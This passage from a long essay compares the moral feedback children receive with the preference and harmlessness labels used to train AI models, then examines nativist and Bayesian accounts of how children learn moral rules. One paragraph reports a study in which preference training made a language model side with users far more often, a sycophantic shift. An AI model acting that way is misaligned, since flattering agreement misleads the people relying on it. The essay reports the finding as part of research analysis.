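By late 2022 Anthropic had also tried replacing human judgments about harm with a model's. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training on 135,296 helpfulness comparisons judged by people and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons judged by a model applying written principles. The second set is four times the size of Anthropic's earlier harmlessness data.

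Developers now use model-written labels for most kinds of judgment, not only harm. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking them. Models wrote prompts or responses in over 99 percent of the 40 million pairs. All the pairs originally labelled by people were in the first stage, which had fewer than a million pairs. After that, models did the checking.

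Their own team of fewer than 20 annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. That is about one judgment for every 220 to 330 pairs in the final set. Even so, in a test on one round of the process, filtering new pairs with people improved the reward model the most, while filtering them with models alone barely improved it.

Recent open models also use far smaller sets. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a model whose developers publish its training data, describes mixing two kinds of preference pair, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the amounts. A GPT model judged 125,000 of the pairs. For another 125,000, the developers had a large model write one response and a very small model write the other, and assumed, without having the pairs judged, that the large model's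 response was better. A further 10,000 pairs cover longer conversations, for a total of 260,000.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. For safety, the developers compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when instructed to refuse, and chose the model's. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe that reuses the prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data but not the human choices. Instead, one of Liu and colleagues' reward models scores new responses to those prompts.

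Some training has no fixed number of labels. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained a model on about 2,000 real user queries, each with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model had written in advance. Each rubric can score any number of responses. If the model wrote eight responses to each query and went through the queries five times, it would get 80,000 scores from 2,000 rubrics. Similarly, a family with ten rules on the fridge can apply them any number of times.

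The table leaves out current closed models because there is no comparable total for them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave full counts for the early models described above. Anthropic's more recent figures, such as the 10,000 conversations in *Teaching Claude Why*, cover single experiments, not everything that went into a product.

| Dataset | Size | Who judged | Part about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,000 rankings | About 40 contractors | Not separate |
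| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | 162,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | 44,000 |
| *Constitutional AI*, 2022 | 318,000 pairs | Crowdworkers for helpfulness, a model for harm | 183,000 |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 1.4 million pairs | Paid annotators | About 100,000 in one experiment |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 26 million pairs | Mostly models | Not counted |
| *Olmo 3*, 2025 | 260,000 pairs | A model, or an assumption | Not counted |
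| *Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026 | Over 100,000 pairs | Models | Share not given |
| *Rubrics on Trial*, 2026 | About 2,000 rubrics | A model | No fixed number of labels |

### Why a label is not a correction

Most preference pairs have nothing to do with how to treat other people. In Liu and colleagues' data, 40.4 percent of prompts ask for information and 32.7 percent are about writing or fixing code. Choosing the better of two sorting programs is more like telling a child "well done" for a maths answer than "don't bite your sister". So a whole preference dataset should be compared with all the corrections and remarks a child gets (168,000 in the middle case), and only its harm-related part with the 19,000 pieces of moral feedback.

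It isn't always possible to find the harm-related part of a dataset. Liu and colleagues sorted their data by task and had no category for harm. Yet one of their reward models picked the better response in 82.8 percent of harmlessness comparisons on a benchmark, compared with 56.8 percent for an earlier model of the same size. Some of the pairs they listed as requests for information may well involve dangerous information.

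Data that isn't about conduct can also change a model's conduct, and a count of harm-related labels misses this effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 sided with users more than twice as often after preference training as before it. Training pairs that nobody had judged contributed more to the increase than pairs that GPT had judged.

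A developer's idea of harm is also wider than the one Dahl used. Dahl counted hitting, biting and kicking, while Meta's safety categories include terrorism, hate, and medical, legal and financial advice from an unqualified source. Neither matches Turiel's definition of a moral transgression, and each differs from it in a different way.

A preference comparison is also weaker than a correction, because it marks one response as better without marking either as wrong. Meta asked its safety annotators to record both which response they preferred and whether each one was safe. In 18 percent of its safety pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other wasn't. In 47 percent both were safe, and in 35 percent both were unsafe. Ranking two unsafe responses is like a mother watching her son pinch and then shove the baby, and telling him only that the pinch was milder. If the same shares held in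 the 100,000 safety samples from Meta's experiment, only about 18,000 paired a safe response with an unsafe one.

Finally, a model may receive far more signals than people gave. In OpenAI's method for InstructGPT, the chat model is not trained directly on the contractors' rankings. It writes responses, and the reward model scores them. InstructGPT was scored this way on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Anthropic's runs with written principles added more than 960,000 model-written prompts to its existing ones. The guilt that Hoffman describes gives a child similar extra signals, but nobody counts them, so the only fair comparison is between judgments that came from other people.

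### Comparing by labels

The largest dataset, from Liu and colleagues, has 26 million pairs, almost 1,400 times the 19,000 pieces of moral feedback a child receives in the middle case. But this ratio compares only a child's moral feedback with pairs that are mostly about facts and code and were mostly judged by models. Counting all the corrections and remarks a child receives lowers the ratio to about 155. By that count, a child gets about as many signals as there are pairs in Anthropic's 2022 data, and somewhat fewer than in Olmo 3's.

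The size of a dataset also reflects what its developers could collect cheaply, which may be much more than the model needed. Liu and colleagues found that 290,000 of their checked pairs were enough to train a reward model that beat the best earlier open one, which had almost nine times as many parameters. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting set made almost no difference. Meta noticed that its model learned to write detailed, safe refusals after a few thousand examples, and then moved on to preference comparisons to make the refusals more nuanced. Likewise, a child who gets 19,000 pieces of feedback may have needed only 2,000.

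### Comparing by harm-related labels

If we count only feedback about harm, for both children and AI, and only judgments made by humans, two datasets remain. Anthropic's has 44,000 comparisons, about 2 times the middle case for a child, and Meta's has roughly 100,000, about 5 times the middle case. Anthropic's is about the size of the high case and nine times the low one.

This comparison is more robust than the others because it doesn't depend on how models label data, and changing the child's hours or rates within the ranges above doesn't widen the gap to a factor of hundreds or thousands. The gap disappears if we count only the roughly 18,000 safety pairs that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. A child's moral feedback and a human-written harm dataset from 2022 or 2023 are about the same order of magnitude, and the evidence doesn't support a more precise comparison.

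### Comparing by bits

Labels differ in how much information they carry, so the number of bits might seem a fairer measure. A preference comparison carries less than its maximum of one bit if the labelers are unreliable. Suppose each labeler picks the truly better response with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two labelers then agree with probability $A=a^2+(1-a)^2$. Solving for $a$ gives

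$$a=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

and each label carries $1-H(a)$ bits, where $H$ is the same function that gave the information in a mother's "no".

OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, so $a$ is about 0.84 and each comparison carries about 0.36 bits. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. If the two groups were equally reliable, $a$ is about 0.75 and each comparison carries about 0.2 bits, so Anthropic's 44,000 harmlessness comparisons carry about 8,700 bits. The true figure may be higher, because Anthropic threw out comparisons in which the worker had barely any preference, and the rest were probably more reliable. Some disagreement also comes from people wanting different things, which the formula treats as error.

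A ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairwise comparisons, but it carries less information than 36 separate comparisons could. Nine responses can be ordered in $9!$ ways, so the ranking carries at most $\log_2 9!\approx 18.5$ bits, about half the 36 bits that separate comparisons could carry.

Suppose that about 2,500 of the child's 19,000 pieces of feedback are reasons that mention harm. If each reason carries three bits, as "That hurt her" did when Sam had eight possible explanations, and every other piece carries one bit, the total is about 24,000 bits. If Sam had a thousand possible explanations, each reason would carry about ten bits, and the total would be about 42,000. Nobody knows how many explanations a two-year-old considers. His feedback is also noisy, since mothers let many harmful acts pass and siblings scream over fair and unfair losses alike, and no study has measured that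 noise in a way that would allow the same correction. He also learns something when nobody objects to an act, but this total leaves out all such acts.

Counted this way, both totals fall somewhere in the thousands or tens of thousands of bits, and changing one guess can reverse which is larger. These estimates therefore can't show whether a child gets more or less value information than an AI model gets from preference training.

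They are more useful for labels that models write. The 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI* came from written principles, and a model that applies a principle a thousand times learns nothing more about what its writers wanted. English text carries about one bit per letter by a common estimate, so a 3,000-letter page of principles would carry about 3,000 bits about its writers' intentions, however many pairs a model labeled with it. The model had already learned whatever else it needed to apply the page, such as what counts as harm or cruelty, from pretraining or earlier human labels. Olmo 3's unjudged pairs are the extreme case, because all 125,000 labels rest on one human decision to treat the larger model's answers as better.

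## The argument that children need an innate moral grammar

Whether 19,000 pieces of moral feedback in ten years are enough depends on what a child has to learn from them. Moral nativists think they are too few. They argue that children come to know more about right and wrong than experience could teach them, so part of that knowledge must be innate. Pope and Belrose also start from the idea that children pick up values quickly, but they conclude from this that values are simple.

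### The original argument, about grammar

Nativists borrowed the argument from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky used it to show that children are born with some knowledge of how languages work. Linguists call it the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. It has the same steps whatever the subject:

1. Children come to follow a principle, P.
2. What they experience fits some rivals of P equally well.
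3. A learner with no bias toward P would often settle on a rival.
4. Children don't settle on a rival.
5. So something innate steers children toward P.

Chomsky's best-known example is how English speakers turn statements into questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child who heard only short sentences could conclude that the first "is" moves to the front. That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause. Chomsky thought that children rarely hear the longer questions that would show which rule is right, yet they don't make the mistake.

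Children could do without an innate grammar if their parents corrected their grammatical mistakes. In 1970, the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied recordings of young children talking with their mothers. They found that a mother's approval depended on whether the child had said something true, and hardly at all on whether the sentence was grammatical. When one girl in Brown's recordings said "There's the animal farmhouse", her mother objected because the building was a lighthouse. Information that something is not allowed is called negative evidence, and their result suggested that children get very little of it about grammar. Later researchers noticed that parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence in its correct form, which may give the child some of the same information.

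Philosophers and linguists still disagree about the argument. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, treat it as one of the two central arguments for innate structure in the mind generally. The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz wrote in 2002 that no one had yet given a good example to support it, partly because sentences that children supposedly never hear turn up in ordinary text.

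### The moral version

English speakers can tell that "Romeo loves Juliet" is grammatical and "Him loves her" isn't, but few can explain why. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, think people also make moral judgments by applying principles without being able to state them. They took the comparison from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested it in 1971. A moral grammar is a proposed innate set of such principles.

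Three writers did most to turn the comparison into a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, pointed out that ordinary people seem to apply subtle moral principles that nobody explicitly taught them, and suggested that these might be innate.

The philosopher Susan Dwyer based her version on the distinction between moral and conventional rules, which children begin to draw between the ages of two and three. According to Prinz's *Is Morality Innate?* (2007), she argues that parents never spell out the distinction and punish children for breaking both kinds of rule. Parenting styles also vary a great deal, yet children everywhere seem to end up with the same distinction. Dwyer (2006) later proposed that the innate principles have settings that a child's surroundings fix, so moral views can differ from place to place, much as some languages put prepositions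 before the noun and others after it.

A theory of innate moral grammar has to allow for large differences between cultures. Rebecca Saxe, a cognitive scientist, describes a dilemma in which a man can get to a wedding on time only by stealing a bus ticket. Most American children and adults say he shouldn't take it. In the Indian city of Mysore, 98 percent of children and 85 percent of adults say he should. In each place, most children agree with most adults. This fits Dwyer's settings, but ordinary learning would produce the same pattern.

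John Mikhail, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008) that no known process of teaching or imitation accounts for the moral knowledge of even young children. Critics object that parents obviously do teach children to be good, and he replies that they have mistaken what children learn. Teaching could explain a list of commands such as "share your toys", but he argues that children's moral knowledge looks more like a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he wrote that none of the evidence for an innate moral faculty was conclusive, but that together it gave the idea at least modest support.

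### A principle that nobody teaches

Mikhail's favourite example is a pair of stories about a runaway train that is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can throw a switch to send the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the other, the only way to stop the train is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Either act would kill one person and save five, but most people say the bystander may throw the switch and may not push the man.

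The principle of double effect accounts for the difference. It allows someone pursuing a greater good to cause a harm that he foresees but doesn't intend, and forbids him to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The bystander would be glad if the man on the side track jumped clear, because the five would still be safe, but the plan to push the large man would fail if he grabbed the railing.

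The footbridge story also involves touching the victim, so a rule against hurting people with your own hands would give the same two answers. Philosophers have therefore invented a closer pair, in which the side track loops back toward the five and the train has to hit something heavy on the loop to stop. In one version the heavy object is a man, and in the other it is an iron weight with a man standing in front of it. The bystander throws a switch and touches nobody in either version, but only the first uses the man's body to stop the train. In the web survey that Hauser's group ran, more people approved of throwing the switch in the version with the weight. The gap was much smaller than the one between the switch and the footbridge, so much of what people feel about the footbridge must come from something other than double effect.

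*Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) proposed that people might compute such answers by representing an action as a tree of descriptions. In the footbridge case, the trunk runs from moving one's arms to pushing the man to stopping the train to saving the five, so the harm is on the trunk, whereas in the switch case the death is on a side branch. In three experiments with 125 adults, the judgments were widely shared and matched the trees' predictions.

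When Mikhail and colleagues asked the same adults for their reasons, they gave widely different ones and consistently failed to state the principle that fitted their answers. They were often puzzled when a small change in the wording changed their judgment. Mikhail and colleagues inferred that adults don't teach such principles explicitly, since they can't put them into words. They concluded that the principles grow out of an innate faculty.

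That inference is too quick, because parents can give children evidence of a rule without being able to state it. Parents who couldn't explain a single rule of grammar give their children thousands of examples of grammatical speech every day by talking. Similarly, a mother who can't state the principle of double effect might react more angrily when her son hurts someone as a means to get what he wants than when he hurts someone as a side effect. She can't teach him the principle in words, but she could still give him the other two kinds of evidence, feedback and exposure.

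### Whether children hold the principle

The argument requires children to hold the principle before they could have learned it, but Mikhail and colleagues' 125 subjects were between 18 and 60 years old. A forty-year-old has had decades to pick up the principle from films, news reports and arguments. In one experiment that gave young children similar dilemmas, their answers resembled those of adults and agreed closely with those of their own mothers. Shared genes, shared conversation or a response common to all people could each explain the agreement between children and their mothers.

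Double effect depends on what a person intends, and young children often judge by what happened. Four-year-olds in Europe and North America say that a boy who trips and knocks a girl over is naughtier than a boy who tries to hit her and misses. By about seven, children clearly say the opposite. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that judging by intentions completely replaces judging by outcomes. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) note that later researchers have forcefully challenged this, so the change is probably one of emphasis. Still, a child who thinks the clumsy boy is naughtier isn't yet making full use of the information that double effect requires.

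This also counts against premise 4, that children don't settle on a rival. Many four-year-olds seem to prefer judging by outcome, a rival of judging by intention. They give it up during the years when parents and teachers are telling them "he didn't mean to". In the grammar tests, by contrast, children don't produce the faulty question.

Adults don't always look at intentions either. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) describes moral judgments as ranging from depending entirely on what the wrongdoer had in mind to not depending on it at all, according to the situation and the stakes. If the weight given to intention shifts this much, a child can't just inherit one fixed rule about it. A nativist could reply that the child inherits the capacity to weigh intentions and learns when to use it, but then learning has to explain more of the child's moral judgments.

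Double effect may also not be a moral principle. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that the difference between means and side effects influences moral judgment through a more general habit of mind. People are more likely to call a harm intentional when it was a means, and they blame intentional harms more. A child who could tell what people intend, and who had learned that hurting someone on purpose is worse than doing it by accident, would then treat harms used as means differently from side effects, without being taught to and without a moral grammar. In his thesis, *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, Noel Martin goes further and argues that people may lack the innate contents that the theory assigns to them.

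### Whether children's experience is too thin

Jesse Prinz, a philosopher who thinks morality is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, accepts the form of the argument. He writes that if someone found a moral rule that children learn without enough evidence, the case for nativism would be very strong, but he doesn't think anyone has found one.

Against Dwyer, he argues that children get plenty of evidence about which rules are moral, because parents enforce moral and conventional rules differently. He cites research suggesting that parents tend to respond to moral violations with power assertion and appeals to rights, and to violations of convention with reasoning and appeals to social order. He also describes what he saw at a party with four children of about eighteen months. When one child hurt another, the parents scolded angrily, sent the child to the corner or demanded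 an apology, but none of them got angry about manners.

The observed counts support his conclusion better than his description of parents. The mothers in Dahl's study were firmer about harm but didn't give fewer reasons for it, and in the preschools Nucci and Turiel observed, the victims' objections were a better clue than anything the teachers did. This also answers Dwyer's point about parenting styles, because children have playmates who yell when somebody hits them, whether their parents explain everything or nothing.

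Moral feedback also seems far more common than grammar correction. At Dahl's rate, a mother would object to harm thousands of times in her child's first few years. If P is "don't hurt people" or "hitting is a different kind of wrong from jumping rope indoors", premise 2 looks false.

Prinz considers how Dwyer might reply. Children learn from their own misdeeds that bullying is wrong, but they also condemn embezzlement and axe murder, which no child has been corrected for. Prinz thinks children can generalize to such cases because adults tell them not to harm others, a rule that covers axes as well as fists. Where no such general rule exists, as with norms about rank or sex, he predicts that children will be bad at guessing what adults think. Researchers could test this prediction, and its failure would greatly strengthen the nativist case.

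The argument is harder to dismiss when P is double effect. Suppose Leo shoves Ada off a swing because he wants it. "Don't hurt people", "don't hurt people with your hands" and double effect all forbid this, so a scolding doesn't help him choose between them. To separate the rules he would need unusual cases:

- Leo runs to the swing through Ada's sandcastle, knowing he will crush it. If his mother is milder about this than about the shove, hurting someone in passing may be less bad than doing it to get something.
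- Leo tells Ada her dog has run away, so that she'll leave the swing. He hasn't touched her. If his mother is as angry as she was about the shove, the rule isn't only about hands.

Ordinary childhoods contain such incidents, but nobody has counted them. In the middle estimate, a child receives about 11,500 pieces of moral feedback before the sixth birthday. If one in a hundred came from a case that separates these rules, about 115 would be useful. If one in a thousand did, 11 or 12 would be, and premise 2 would be close to true for feedback alone. Dahl's team filmed its visits to families with toddlers, so researchers could look for these cases in the footage.

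Nativists therefore have trouble finding a good example, because children's experience covers the principles they certainly hold well, and children may not hold the principles it may not cover, such as double effect. In *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman replied to Prinz and another critic, the philosopher Ron Mallon, that some of the objections were premature because so little was known about moral psychology. Mallon had granted in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* that the comparison with language could be weak and still be a useful guide to research. The approach still has defenders, including Mahlmann (2023) in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*.

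### What a learner brings to the evidence

According to Premise 3, a learner without a bias toward P would often pick a rival. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues dispute this. They argue that a learner who reasons well about probabilities and notices which examples never come up may be able to learn the right rule from the examples children hear, without having favoured it from the start.

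Kim Sterelny, also a philosopher, attributes more of children's moral learning to adults. In *Moral nativism* (2010), he accepts that people develop moral thinking reliably and that it is probably an evolved adaptation. But he argues that adults support moral learning by organising the environment in which children learn, and that no persuasive version of the poverty argument applies to morality. The Batek girl who carries a portion of food to every family is a good example, because adults have arranged her errand so that she can only do it properly by sharing.

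Even if all four premises were true, "something innate" could be much less than a moral grammar. Prinz illustrates this with a flea circus, in which fleas seem to play catch with a tiny ball. The trainer has coated the ball with a chemical that fleas dislike, so each flea knocks it away toward the next. The game depends on an innate aversion to the chemical rather than an innate talent for catch. Prinz thinks that people are naturally sociable and find others' distress unpleasant, and that these tendencies, together with punishment and the practical needs of living in a group, lead every society to make rules against some harms. Hoffman's theory of induction also depends on an innate tendency of this kind, since a mother who tells her son "That hurt her" relies on him minding that his sister is crying.

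### A boy from the woods and babies with puppets

Another way to test nativism is to look for a moral sense in children who have had almost no moral experience. Prinz discusses the case of Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a forest in southern France around 1800, apparently after years alone. His teacher, the physician Jean Itard, tested whether he had a sense of justice by punishing him unfairly. After Victor had worked well for two hours and expected praise, Itard threw his books around the room and dragged him toward the dark closet used to punish him. Victor, who had always submitted to punishments he deserved, fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted and called it "incontestable proof" that the boy could feel injustice.

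Prinz isn't convinced. By then Itard had been punishing Victor for stealing for some time, so the boy had already received a good deal of moral feedback. Victor was also prone to tantrums, and even a rat may react violently when punishment suddenly replaces an expected reward.

Babies offer better evidence, because researchers can test many of them. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, then at Yale, showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from behind, and another pushed it back down. When the researchers offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants that young have had hardly any moral correction, and most can't yet hit anyone on purpose. Hamlin later argued that such preferences don't appear to come from socialization or from specifically moral experience.

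Other researchers suspected that the infants were responding to something simpler. For instance, the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and the infants may have just liked the bouncing. A 2018 review of many such experiments found that about two thirds of infants chose the kinder character, but it also found signs that researchers had left some null results unpublished.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a group of laboratories that run the same experiment together, which included Hamlin. Its results, published in late 2024, covered 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, tested in 37 laboratories on five continents. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49 percent chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an object with no eyes, 56 percent chose the one that had pushed it up. Both results were indistinguishable from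 chance. If about half of the infants saw the climber, chance would typically move the result by only about three percentage points, so a preference as strong as two thirds would have been hard to miss.

Supporters of the original finding can point out that the laboratories tested only the hill scene and showed it on video, while Hamlin and her colleagues had performed it live. Babies may follow a live show better, and they may find other scenes easier to understand, such as one character helping another to open a box. These explanations are reasonable, but researchers need to test them on a similar scale before the infant studies can count as strong evidence. The preference could also develop after ten months, but it would then be harder to separate from what the child had learned.

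Even a reliable preference for helpers would not amount to a moral judgment. According to *Moral Development* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most definitions of morality include a concern with how we *ought* to treat each other. A baby who reaches for the helper shows only that she likes that character. For Prinz, a moral attitude also involves a tendency to blame oneself for the acts one condemns in others, and toddlers twice as old as these babies don't clearly show it. He saw no remorse when the children at his party hurt each other.

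## How a learner can infer a moral rule from a few examples

Nichols and his colleagues reject the premise that a learner without an innate bias would often settle on the wrong rule. Suppose Leo's mother has scolded him for hitting, shoving, biting and throwing sand. The scoldings fit a rule against hurting people, but they also fit a wider rule that he must stop other children from hurting each other too. If his mother held the wider rule, she would probably have scolded him at some point for standing by, and she never has. Each further scolding for hurting someone, with none for standing by, makes the wider rule less likely.

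Among rules that fit all the examples, a learner should favour the one that covers the fewest cases, and should favour it more strongly with each new example. Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. The philosopher Joshua May illustrates it with dice in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). A friend on the phone picks a die from a set of dice with six to ten sides and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one to produce that exact sequence.

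### Five corrections and two rules

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, write the principle as

$$p(D\mid h)=\left[\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right]^n$$

Here $h$ is a candidate rule, $\text{size}(h)$ is the number of cases it covers, and $D$ is the set of $n$ examples. The formula gives the probability of getting those examples if $h$ is the true rule and each example is drawn at random from the cases $h$ covers. If any example falls outside the rule, the probability is zero. The learner multiplies this probability by the rule's prior, which is how plausible the rule seemed beforehand, and compares the results across candidate rules.

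Say Leo is choosing between a narrow rule that forbids 10 kinds of act and a broad rule that forbids those and 10 more. He starts out thinking the broad rule four times as likely. His mother then corrects him five times, always for something both rules forbid. The odds for the narrow rule become

$$\frac{(1/10)^5}{(1/20)^5}\times\frac{1}{4}=\frac{32}{4}=8$$

Each correction doubles the odds the learner gives the rule. He starts at 4 to 1 against it, so two corrections bring him to even odds and three more bring him to 8 to 1 in favor. At the rate Dahl measured, a mother corrects harm five times in about seven and a half hours.

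Leo would need more corrections if the rules were closer in size. If the broad rule forbade only one extra kind of act, he would need 15 to cancel his first opinion and 37 to reach odds of 8 to 1. Even 37 is less than a week of corrections at Dahl's rate, so on these assumptions a child could learn a good deal from sparse feedback.

### Causing harm and letting it happen

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the size principle to explain why people distinguish between doing something and allowing it. An act-based rule forbids causing an outcome, while an outcome-based rule forbids causing or allowing it. Most people treat "Don't steal" as act-based, since it doesn't oblige them to stop thieves. The act-based rule is smaller because it forbids only some of what the outcome-based rule forbids.

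The argument depends on children hearing mostly about their own actions. According to May, everyday experience and a collection of recorded conversations with children suggest that they do. Partington and colleagues, citing Cole Wright and Bartsch, add that parents seldom state moral rules outright, and that when they do, they mostly say things like "no!" or "don't!" But parents sometimes demand help too, as in "We must rescue him", one of the caregiver sentences that Ramezani and colleagues printed. One remark like "Why didn't you help her up?" would count heavily against an act-based rule, so the argument also depends on such remarks being rare.

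The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), on Judgment Misguided, describes experiments in which participants saw examples of people breaking a rule through actions that caused a certain outcome. The participants applied the rule to similar actions, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent the outcome.

Ayars and Nichols (2017) note in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough for participants to infer the narrow rule. The size principle predicts a weaker inference if the broad rule is only twice as big, because one example then favors the narrow rule by just 2 to 1. If there are nine harms a person could have prevented for each one he caused, one example favors the narrow rule by 10 to 1. Nobody knows what sizes the participants had in mind.

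Ayars and Nichols consider whether people already expect rules to be act-based. The expectation could be innate, but they suggest that people learn it from the rules they already know. They call this expectation an overhypothesis, a belief about what a whole class of things is like. If Leo has opened ten packets of sweets and each held a single flavour, he can infer from one strawberry sweet in the next packet that the rest are strawberry too. Similarly, a learner who starts with no idea how common act-based rules are, and then meets 50 rules that are all act-based, should expect the next one to be act-based with a probability of 51/52, or about 98 percent.

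Anyone who can follow an experimenter's instructions already knows many rules, so we can't tell from the bias alone whether it is learned or innate. If the person then learns several outcome-based rules in a row, a learned bias should weaken, but a fixed innate one should not.

Nichols extends the approach in *Rational Rules* (2021), and May explains how it applies to double effect. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child whose parents scold him mostly for hurting people on purpose should infer a rule against intended harm. Leo might then not need unusual cases, such as running through Ada's sandcastle, to separate the two rules directly. But a rule against intended harm isn't quite double effect, which excuses a foreseen harm only when it serves a greater good. Leo would still have to learn that getting to the swing first isn't a good enough reason to cause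 one.

May also objects that people often wrong each other through omissions and side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. The size principle can account for these wrongs if somebody complains about them, because a complaint about a forgotten birthday rules out any version of the rule that covers only deliberate acts. But then the theory's predictions depend on how often children hear each kind of complaint.

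### A test with ribbons and hats

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle with 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8. They described an island of about 100 inhabitants, divided into two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and were told of each, "This is against the rule." They had to decide whether the rule also applied to the other group, and then did the same for another item of clothing, such as a hat.

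The experimenters varied how much of the island the sampled group made up. If the rule covers everyone and the group is a fifth of the island, the chance that all four examples come from it is $0.2^4$, or 1 in 625, so the learner should conclude that the rule covers only that group. If the group is four fifths of the island, the chance is about 41 percent, so the four examples are much weaker evidence that the rule covers only the group. The table shows how often people applied the rule beyond the sampled group, next to the prediction of a model that starts with no preference between the two rules.

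| Sampled group's share of the island | Model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

Adults' answers shifted in the direction the model predicts. So did those of the 7- and 8-year-olds, who restricted the rule to the sampled group in 33 percent of trials when the group was small and 18 percent when it was large. The 5- and 6-year-olds applied the rule to everybody about 60 percent of the time in both conditions, although their explanations of the rule varied somewhat with group size. Some children may not have followed the task, since in 22 percent of trials children didn't apply the rule even to the group in the video.

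Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias toward rules that include everyone. That bias can't explain the whole pattern, because it should be the same whatever the size of the group. To match the adults' answers, the model would need starting odds of about 240 to 1 for the inclusive rule when the group was a fifth of the island, but about 2 to 1 when it was four fifths. By the formula, going from the smaller group to the larger one should have multiplied the odds of the inclusive rule by 256, but it multiplied the adults' odds by about 2.4. Either adults give each example much less weight than the formula does, or they didn't think of the four examples as random picks.

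An inclusive bias would help a child learn rules about harm. If Leo assumes that rules cover everybody, one scolding for hitting Ada will lead him to expect trouble for hitting the boy next door too. But this is a starting assumption, and the 5- and 6-year-olds' judgments gave no sign that they were drawing the statistical inference. The experiment also used ribbons, which hurt nobody, so it doesn't show how children reason about rules against hurting people. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, which pooled studies of 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, found that the evidence children had affected how they learned new norms.

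### Corrections that are not random picks

The formula assumes that somebody draws the examples from the cases the rule covers. A mother who lists things Leo mustn't do to other children comes close to that, but most corrections are responses to whatever the child has just done.

Suppose Leo never does any of the 10 extra acts that only the broad rule forbids. His mother has had no reason to correct them, so he can't conclude anything from her silence. Both rules then predict his five corrections equally well, the factor of 32 disappears, and he again favors the broad rule 4 to 1. If he does the extra acts as often as the others and nobody objects, the narrow rule regains its advantage, but the evidence for it comes from the acts that drew no reaction.

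A child can learn more from a parent's silence if the parent reliably objects to wrong acts. If she objects to six in ten, each act she lets pass multiplies the odds by 2.5 in favor of a narrow rule that permits the act over a broad rule that forbids it. If she objects to one in ten, it multiplies them by only 1.1.

This weakens the explanation of act-based rules. Leo probably often stands by while other children quarrel, but his mother is less likely to notice that than to notice him throwing sand. She may say nothing even if she thinks he ought to help, so her silence is weak evidence that he doesn't have to.

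Parents also make mistakes. Under the formula as written, one mistaken scolding for something outside the narrow rule would eliminate that rule. A sensible learner allows for error. Suppose Leo assumes that one correction in ten is a mistake, equally likely to fall on any of the 20 kinds of act. His five corrections then favour the narrow rule by about 25 to 1 instead of 32 to 1. A sixth correction, for something outside the narrow rule, would cut that to about 2.5 to 1, which isn't enough to overcome his initial odds of 4 to 1 against that rule.

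Random mistakes average out as corrections accumulate, but one-sided ones don't. If Leo's parents scold him for hitting the baby and ignore it when he hits other children, then 20 scoldings favour "don't hit the baby" by about a million to one over a rule that covers twice as many acts. Partington and colleagues describe troubling narrow norms as a "garbage in, garbage out" problem. They mention the Mbuti, who, according to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A Mbuti child who learned this rule would have learned his community's values correctly. May makes a similar point about Nichols's theory. In that theory, the evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, and this may be a poor guide to what is right.

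### Learning from other people's choices

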